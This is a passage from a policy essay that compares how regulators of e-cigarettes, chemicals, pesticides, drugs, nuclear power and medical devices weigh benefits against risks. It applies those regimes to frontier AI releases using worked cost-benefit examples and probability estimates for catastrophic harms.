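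They also found that much of the use of treated seeds wasn't aimed at any particular pest, so farmers seem to have been buying them as a precaution. That can be reasonable for an individual farmer even if it does little good on average. If insects attack 1 field in 20 and treatment saves $60 an acre there, the average benefit is $3 an acre, which isn't worth it if treatment costs $8 an acre. In a district where insects attack 1 field in 3, the average benefit is $20 an acre, which more than covers the cost.

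The industry disputed the finding. CropLife America, which represents pesticide makers, pointed out in AgroPages' *CropLife America commented on EPA's report on neonicotinoid and soybeans* (2014) that EPA had acknowledged its data were incomplete. CropLife expected public comments to give a much more positive picture, and said seed treatments protect plants at their most vulnerable stage. A representative of Bayer, one of the manufacturers, called the memo's recommendations "misguided" (Field Advisor, 2014). The American Seed Trade Association and CropLife America (2015) then sent EPA formal comments.

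The industry was right that a national average can hide places where a seed treatment is valuable, but that supports treating seeds only in those places. Companies that sell the treatment also have better access than anyone else to data on where it works, and could have published more of it before EPA asked.

EPA staff answered the comments in December 2017 in *Biological and Economic Analysis Division (BEAD) Response to Public Comments* (Myers, Mallampalli and Wyatt). The finding of little benefit didn't lead to a ban, and the restrictions on neonicotinoids that EPA proposed in January 2020 would still have let companies treat soybean seeds. Such a finding removes the easiest argument for accepting a risk, but it doesn't decide a case by itself, because the agency also has to find that the risk is too large for the benefit that remains.

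Like EPA, AI developers tend to assume that customers wouldn't pay for a product that didn't help them. But a company might buy an AI subscription for every employee because its competitors have, much as a farmer might buy treated seeds just in case. Farmers could often compare their own field with a neighbour's untreated one, and companies are less likely to have such a comparison.

### Approval on credit

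Sometimes a regulator can't wait for conclusive proof, because patients with no other treatment would suffer in the meantime. Under accelerated approval, FDA lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run another trial to confirm that benefit.

FDA approved Makena this way in 2011, to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. The evidence came from a trial of 463 women, in which a little over a third of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with more than half of those who received a placebo. Babies born later are usually healthier, but the trial hadn't shown that the drug made babies healthier. FDA therefore required a second trial, called PROLONG.

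PROLONG was more than three times as large, and its results came out in 2019. About 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies whose mothers took Makena were no healthier than the others. FDA's drug reviewers proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. JD Supra describes nearly three years of argument, in which the manufacturer, Covis, offered to limit Makena to women at especially high risk and to run new studies on them. FDA held a public hearing in October 2022, and its outside advisers recommended withdrawal. In April 2023, the agency withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions (FDA, 2023).

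Covis's proposal had some basis, because women in the first trial had a much higher risk of premature birth than those in the second, so the drug might have worked for them. But a company can nearly always find a group that a failed trial didn't study well enough. If a new hypothesis were enough to keep a drug on sale, a failed trial would almost never lead to a drug's withdrawal. Healio's *FDA requires withdrawal of preterm birth prevention drug approval* (2023) reports that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said in the agency's press release that a favourable balance of benefits and risks is "the touchstone" of drug approval.

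Makena kept its provisional credit for 12 years, including about four after the evidence stopped supporting it, partly because a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry. RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (2023) notes that confirmatory trials are often late and that FDA has mostly relied on companies to withdraw failed drugs voluntarily. In late 2022, Congress let FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the withdrawal procedure.

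The EU court wouldn't let the Commission authorise chromium trioxide first and collect the missing data later. American drug law allows this through accelerated approval, but for a specific claim that a specific trial can refute, and for patients who hope to benefit from the drug themselves. The Commission's monitoring duties, by contrast, were meant to fill a gap in the evidence of harm to workers.

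An AI developer could claim provisional credit for a new product whose benefits it hasn't had time to measure. Penda's AI adviser for clinicians has a history similar to Makena's. The first study found promising results for the quality of notes and treatment plans, but a later trial of patients' health was inconclusive. If a regulator had given OpenAI credit for healthier patients after the first study, the regulator would have had to decide what to do with that credit after the second. An inconclusive result is harder to deal with than a clear failure, so a regulator needs rules for it before the trial starts.

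### Comparing the four systems

| System | Comparator | Burden of proof | Independent checking | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flavoured e-cigarettes (US) | Tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, unless safeguards are very strict | Maker | FDA reviews the maker's studies | Possible if youth use rises or benefits fall short |
| Hazardous chemicals (EU) | What applicant and customers would do without authorisation | Applicant, including for its customers' uses | Two expert committees and public comments | Authorisations have review dates; courts can annul them |
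| Pesticides (US) | No treatment, or other pest control | Maker, though EPA rarely asks for proof that farm pesticides work | EPA's biologists and economists, with public comments | Review at least every 15 years; EPA can restrict or cancel a use |
| Accelerated drug approval (US) | Usually placebo or standard treatment | Maker, before and after approval | FDA and outside advisers | Possible after a failed or delayed trial |

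All four regimes formally put the burden of proof on the company, but how much this matters in practice varies. An e-cigarette maker with weak evidence can't legally start selling. A pesticide maker with an existing approval keeps selling while EPA investigates, and Covis kept selling Makena while it argued with FDA. Delay helps a company whose product is already on the market, so the review dates in EU authorisations are a useful safeguard. They require an applicant that wants to continue to make its case again, rather than wait for a regulator to build a case against it.

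The regulators rely mostly on evidence from applicants. FDA mainly reads studies that companies paid for, and the European committees work from applicants' figures. Their checks are still independent because the regulator can demand more data, ask specialists to look for mistakes, and refuse the application. The soybean memo was the closest to a fully independent assessment and the least favourable to the product.

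### Where AI doesn't fit

All of these systems start from a named use, which lets a regulator choose a sensible comparator and decide which harms to look for. Makena was for women with a history of premature birth, and Ugitech's chromium trioxide was for one purpose in one place. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The clinics might use it to write notes, a student to learn chemistry, and a criminal group to attack a water supply, and people will find more uses after the release. The broader chromium trioxide application covered only a few categories of use, all of which involved coating or treating surfaces, and it was still too broad for its evidence.

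A developer could prove its benefits for a few important uses, such as clinical notes, and claim nothing for the rest. That would be more honest than extrapolating to everyone, but it wouldn't confine the model to those uses. Doctors can prescribe a drug for purposes FDA hasn't approved, but a patient still has to find a willing doctor, whereas anyone with an account can put a general-purpose model to a new use. The developer would therefore be weighing the risks of the whole release against benefits proven for only a small part of it. It can narrow that gap by offering riskier abilities only to approved customers, as Glas did with its age lock, but it needs good evidence that the restriction works.

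A confirmatory trial might also finish after people have stopped using the model, because developers replace their models within months. A three-year trial is more tolerable for a drug, which doctors may prescribe for thirty years. A regulator could instead ask for evidence about a type of product, such as AI advice in clinics, and require a smaller study to show that each new model performs at least as well as the last. The smaller study would not measure the new model's improvements.

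The larger difference is that no American agency licenses the release of general-purpose models, and the European AI Office supervises developers without approving each model in advance. A developer can therefore decide for itself whether something else makes up for a gap in its evidence, whereas Glas had to persuade FDA that its age lock made up for its failure to show that its mango pods outperformed tobacco-flavoured ones.

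## Can benefits to users justify risks to bystanders?

Even if a developer could prove to a regulator that its customers benefit, many of the people at risk might get none of the benefit. In the invented example, the clinics save money, while people in another region may lose their water supply.

In older dangerous industries, engineers and regulators usually check first whether the risk is too high for anyone to have to bear, then whether the company could reasonably reduce it, and only then whether the benefits justify what remains. By that standard, users' gains can justify small risks to bystanders, but not large risks or ones the developer could have avoided at a reasonable cost. Catastrophes are harder to judge because their probabilities are mostly guesses, and a different guess can reverse the answer.

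### Britain's limits

The British approach began with nuclear power. In a 1986 report on the planned Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations is tolerable. HSE later published limits for industry in general, including the individual limits described earlier and one for accidents that kill many people:

| Yearly risk | HSE's view |
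|---|---|
| Death of a worker: above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable, except for a few unusual groups |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them: above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people: above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |
| Death of any individual: below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limits for individuals rarely matter in practice, because most industries keep risks far below them. The limit for large accidents is more relevant to AI. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of an attack on the water supply that would kill 50 of the 10 million people who depend on it. Each person's yearly risk of death is only 1 in 100 million, far below the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. But a 1 in 500 chance is ten times HSE's limit for an accident of this size. A developer that reported only the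 risk to an average person would make the release look harmless.

HSE based its limit for large accidents on a political decision about industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the danger they posed, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, so an AI regulator shouldn't simply copy the number. It could copy the process, in which elected politicians, rather than a company, accepted a risk on the public's behalf.

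### When is a safeguard too expensive?

A company whose risks are within the limits must still reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. In the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned the roof and sides of a mine road, the Court of Appeal held that a company may leave out a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE tells its inspectors to count the company's money, time and trouble, including lost productivity, but to ignore whether the company can afford the measure.

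HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts this as a formula. If C is the cost of a measure, B is the value of the harm it prevents and D is the disproportion factor, the company must adopt the measure unless

C / B > D

HSE doesn't fix D in advance, but as a rule of thumb its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

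Suppose the attack would cause $10 billion in damage but kill fewer than 50 people, so the limit for large accidents doesn't apply. A better filter would halve the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, preventing $10 million in expected damage a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the developer could leave the filter out if it cost more than $10 million a year. With a factor of 2, it would have to spend up to $20 million a year, and with a factor of 10, up to $100 million.

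A factor of 10 protects bystanders very strongly. The ten clinic-software companies and their clinics gain $55 million a year, and the developer would have to install the filter even if the filter made the model useless to all of them. With a factor of 2, the developer could refuse to install it in that case. It's unclear whether customers' losses should count as part of C. Inspectors consider the company's own sacrifice, but when HSE assesses new regulations, it also counts lost convenience and choice for consumers.

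Some users' gains also affect how much harm the filter prevents. If the filter blocks people who defend computer systems, some security flaws will stay open and attackers may use them. HSE subtracts this kind of harm from a measure's benefit when the harm comes from the same hazard. Evidence that defenders need the model, unlike evidence that it saves doctors time, can therefore show that the filter prevents less harm than the developer first thought.

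HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a company's only argument. It also warns that a practice may be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it, so a developer couldn't defend a weak filter just by pointing out that its rivals use the same one.

### Patients, neighbours and radiation

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device safety, follows a similar order. A manufacturer chooses and applies safety measures, evaluates the residual risk, and only then considers the benefits (ISO, 2019). Draft guidance quoted in Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* reserves this last step for risks that are still unacceptable and that the manufacturer can't practicably reduce. It also calls for objective evidence of the benefits. A cost-benefit test like the one in Anthropic's Risk Reports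 doesn't by itself show that the company had run out of practicable safeguards.

European medical device law requires more safety measures than "reasonably practicable" suggests. As BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains, manufacturers have to keep adding measures until another would achieve nothing or would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. They also have to look at all the remaining risks together, because several small risks can combine into a large one, according to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*.

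RAPS reports that the standard lets manufacturers count a positive effect on public health, so benefits to people other than the patient can matter. But as with drugs, the patient usually receives most of the benefit and bears most of the risk.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since a plant's neighbours may get no more from its electricity than people who live far away. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, recommended three principles in 2007. Any new use of radiation must do more good than harm. The operator must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. No member of the public may receive more than 1 millisievert a year from planned activities. The ICRP's estimates imply that a dose of 1 millisievert adds roughly a 1 in 18,000 chance of cancer. The limit for workers is 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years.

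The requirement to do more good than harm rules out frivolous uses of radiation even when the dose is tiny. The ICRP considers it unjustified to add radioactive material to toys or jewellery, for example. The dose limit protects people even when the activity is useful, so a plant that powers a million homes still can't expose a family next door to 5 millisieverts a year.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection's limits on radiation doses don't apply to patients. A doctor may give a cancer patient a dose thousands of times higher than the public limit, because the patient is the one who stands to benefit. A developer could make the same distinction by letting informed users accept more risk to themselves than it imposes on bystanders.

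### Benefits can raise the limit, but only once

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would have a company or regulator consider benefits when it sets a risk threshold. If a regulator has already accepted a higher threshold because AI could help patients, a developer that cites help for the same patients to justify exceeding that threshold is counting the benefit twice.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the level of acceptable risk through a democratic process. Until regulators do, they say, developers should set it themselves after consulting the public, and should justify any large departure from other industries' standards with something like a detailed cost-benefit analysis. They illustrate such a limit with a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 50 times the chance of an attack in the invented example, though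 damage to infrastructure can cost much less than $10 billion.

Newer work focuses on outcomes that nobody should have to tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues, proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to discrimination. Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, because developers may have to act before they have reliable data. Imperfect thresholds need a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

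Ziosi and colleagues also ask whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model. In some industries, a company may increase one risk if it reduces others by at least as much. An AI developer might argue, for instance, that its model makes biological attacks slightly more likely but prevents more deaths by protecting hospitals from hackers. That is a stronger argument than citing saved time, because it compares lives with lives. But the people the model protects from hackers may not be the ones it exposes to a biological attack.

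### What an AI safety case would have to show

AI safety cases usually leave benefits out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a typical one, whose main claim is that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The developer can support this claim without showing that the model helps anyone. Benefits may still have influenced what the developer considers unacceptable, but a reader couldn't tell from the safety case.

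Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose a broader argument. Its main claim is that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable, and the supporting claims concern benefit, harm, personal autonomy and justice. For the invented release, a simplified version might look like this:

- Releasing the model is ethically acceptable.
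  - The model brings real benefits.
    - The clinics gain something they couldn't get from existing models.
  - The residual risk is tolerable for everyone.
    - The risk is within the limits for individuals and for large accidents.
    - Any further safeguard would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent.
  - People keep enough control over their own lives.
    - Patients can refuse to let a doctor use the assistant.
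    - Bystanders had a say through a public process.
  - The benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed.
    - Every group that bears a risk also gains something or receives compensation.

All four supporting claims have to hold, so a large benefit can't make up for an intolerable risk. The last claim doesn't hold for the release as described, because the people who depend on the water supply bear a risk and gain nothing. The developer could fix this by giving the water company's engineers early access to the model, as long as this makes the supply safer.

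The University of York, where Porter and colleagues developed the argument, describes it as a high standard, based on a social contract that gives everyone affected equal respect. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines it with more technical safety arguments. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". In the combined argument, an engineer's test of a filter supports a claim about harm, which supports the claim that the whole system is acceptable.

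This argument works best when a developer can list the people affected. *Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and colleagues, applied it to an AI voice agent in healthcare, which has a narrow purpose. Nobody can list everyone affected by a general-purpose model. A developer could also fill in the new claims with vague statements about helping humanity. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and a claim about benefits could easily become the same formality.

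### Could the winners pay the losers?

Many economists would use a less demanding test than fair distribution. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. The ten clinic-software companies and their clinics gain $55 million a year, and the region's expected loss is $20 million. The release passes because the winners could pay the region $20 million and still be $35 million ahead.

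The best defence of the test is that governments make thousands of decisions, so someone who loses from one new road will probably gain from several others. Compensating every loser would be slow and expensive. If officials always choose the option with the largest total gain, most people should end up better off.

This defence fails if the same people keep losing, or if a loss is too large to recover from. Someone who dies in an attack can't benefit from later releases. The test also measures gains and losses by what people would pay, which depends on how rich they are. If a wealthy hospital would pay $1,000 for a feature and a poor farmer could pay only $100 to avoid the resulting danger, the test favours the hospital, even if the farmer stands to lose everything.

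Actually compensating bystanders would solve part of the problem. The expected loss of $20 million a year comes to $2 for each of 10 million people, which the developer could pay through lower water bills. Nobody has asked these people whether they would accept that. Many might, but others would want far more than $2 to live with a 1 in 500 chance of a disaster.

### Does everyone have to agree?

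Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, bystanders can't refuse the risk that criminals will use a released model to attack their water supply. But if every bystander had to consent, nobody could release a powerful model, drive a car or build a chemical plant, even if nearly everyone wanted them to.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a compromise in which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Other people's driving endangers pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also benefit from taxis, deliveries and ambulances. By this standard, a developer doesn't need every bystander's consent, but it has to explain what each group of bystanders gains from a system that allows such releases.

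A democratic decision can substitute for individual consent, as it did at Canvey Island. This works less well for AI because someone can use a model released in California to help attack a city in Nigeria, whose residents can't vote in American elections. International limits would help if countries could agree on them.

### Bystanders also lose when a developer waits

Some bystanders benefit from AI. Diagnosing a patient's infection early can protect other people from catching it, and fixing security flaws makes bystanders' computers safer. Faster economic growth can bring them better jobs and lower prices. Delay therefore harms people too, as Bostrom argues when he compares developing AI to risky surgery.

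In some cases, a release could make the people at risk safer overall. Suppose it makes a drug available three months sooner, and the drug saves ten lives a year in the region with the water supply. Those three months would save 2.5 lives. The 1 in 500 chance each year of an attack that kills 50 people causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year, so the release prevents more deaths on average than it causes if the added danger lasts less than 25 years. If nobody knows in advance who will need the drug, every resident has a reason to want the release.

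HSE's limit for large accidents would still rule out this release, unless HSE found exceptional reasons to allow it. Strict limits can therefore lead to more deaths. HSE accepts some of these extra deaths because it believes society would rather have ten accidents that each kill one person than one accident that kills ten. The residents in the example might reasonably disagree.

A developer using this argument needs evidence that its own release, rather than AI in general, will make the drug available sooner, and that people in the region will be able to get it. Economic growth is an even weaker justification for a single release, because its benefits may take years to reach bystanders and nobody can trace them to a particular model. Defence is a stronger justification if defenders get access before attackers do.

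### A 1% chance of another COVID

The benefits have to be much larger to justify a catastrophic risk. In its August Risk Report, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. About half was lost economic output, and the rest was the value of lives lost and lasting damage to people's physical and mental health. One percent of that total is $160 billion a year for the United States alone, which supports Anthropic's figure.

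That is close to the $172 billion a year that American consumers gain from generative AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But their figure covers every AI tool, and the single release in the earlier worked example had an incremental benefit of only $1.5 billion a year. If that release raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 1.01%, the expected loss would rise by $1.6 billion, which is more than the benefit. No test of a model could detect such a small change in probability.

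The damage estimate is also uncertain. Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the actual number passed a million. But the economy recovered faster than they expected. Including the rest of the world would make the total much larger.

Bystanders could not be compensated for a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because the customers who gained from the model would be among the victims and no developer or insurer could pay for the damage. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". If a developer takes that view of a pandemic, no benefit to its customers can justify the risk of causing one.

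### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examines the most extreme trade-off. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but also carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained, and Jones asks when it should stop.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI raises future consumption by g, but risks a loss worth δ · v. Society should therefore continue as long as

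g > δ · v

Jones estimates that v is now about 6, meaning people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The gain is 10% and the expected loss from a 1% yearly risk is 1% · 6 = 6%, so it's worth starting. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. They should stop when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% and they should never start.

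The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists represent this rate with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, however rich they are. When γ is 2 or more, extra consumption can improve their lives only up to a limit.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
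|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists commonly use values in this range, so the same model can support a one in three chance of extinction or a 2% chance.

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so they can justify a much larger risk. Suppose AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount the future by 1% a year. The discounted length of an average life rises from 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years to 1 / (0.005 + 0.01) = 66.7 years. People who cared only about living longer would then accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%, whatever the value of γ. In a fuller version of the model, Jones also finds that halving the death rate makes risks of around 25% acceptable.

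In Jones's model, everyone shares in the growth and faces the danger. The model doesn't separate users from bystanders, so it can't show whether some people may impose the risk on others. A developer also can't use it to justify an individual release unless that release would make the whole economy grow by 10% a year or halve the death rate.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Both calculations start from an assumed probability, and Anthropic's report shows how widely reasonable guesses can vary. According to Mowshowitz, the company considers three steps towards a disaster with a new biological weapon: a well-resourced group tries to develop one (1–10% for each group), it succeeds (1–10%), and someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident (5–20% per decade). Multiplying the low guesses gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten such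 groups, the range is from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

The high estimate is 400 times the low one. With $16 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $32 billion a year under the high estimate and $80 million under the low one. If the release in the worked example were responsible for a tenth of this risk, its expected harm would be $3.2 billion or $8 million a year. The $1.5 billion benefit is too small to outweigh the harm in the first case and is nearly 200 times the harm in the second.

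Choosing a number between the two estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the kind of average. If both estimates are equally likely to be right, their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100 per decade. The release's share of the expected harm is then $1.6 billion a year, and the release fails. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, which reduces that share to $160 million, and the release passes easily. The arithmetic mean is correct for an expected loss, but it depends almost entirely on the high estimate, which may be the least certain number in the calculation.

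The true range may be even wider. Mowshowitz thinks several of Anthropic's guesses are too low, especially those for accidental release, and Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID.

Long arguments have a similar weakness. Barrett and colleagues studied a small part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component. If it were 95% confident in each, its confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. They say several independent arguments for the same claim could help, but they expect it to be hard to reach the very high confidence that catastrophic risks call for.

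A developer can still do useful calculations with uncertain numbers. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the result changes, especially when they use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against another safeguard. When the uncertainty is large, HSE gives more weight to how bad the consequences could be and requires stricter precautions. A developer that followed this approach couldn't use the 1 in 20,000 estimate alone to argue that its customers' benefits outweigh the risk. It would have to add safeguards until the release was acceptable under the higher estimate too, or find better evidence that the higher estimate is wrong.
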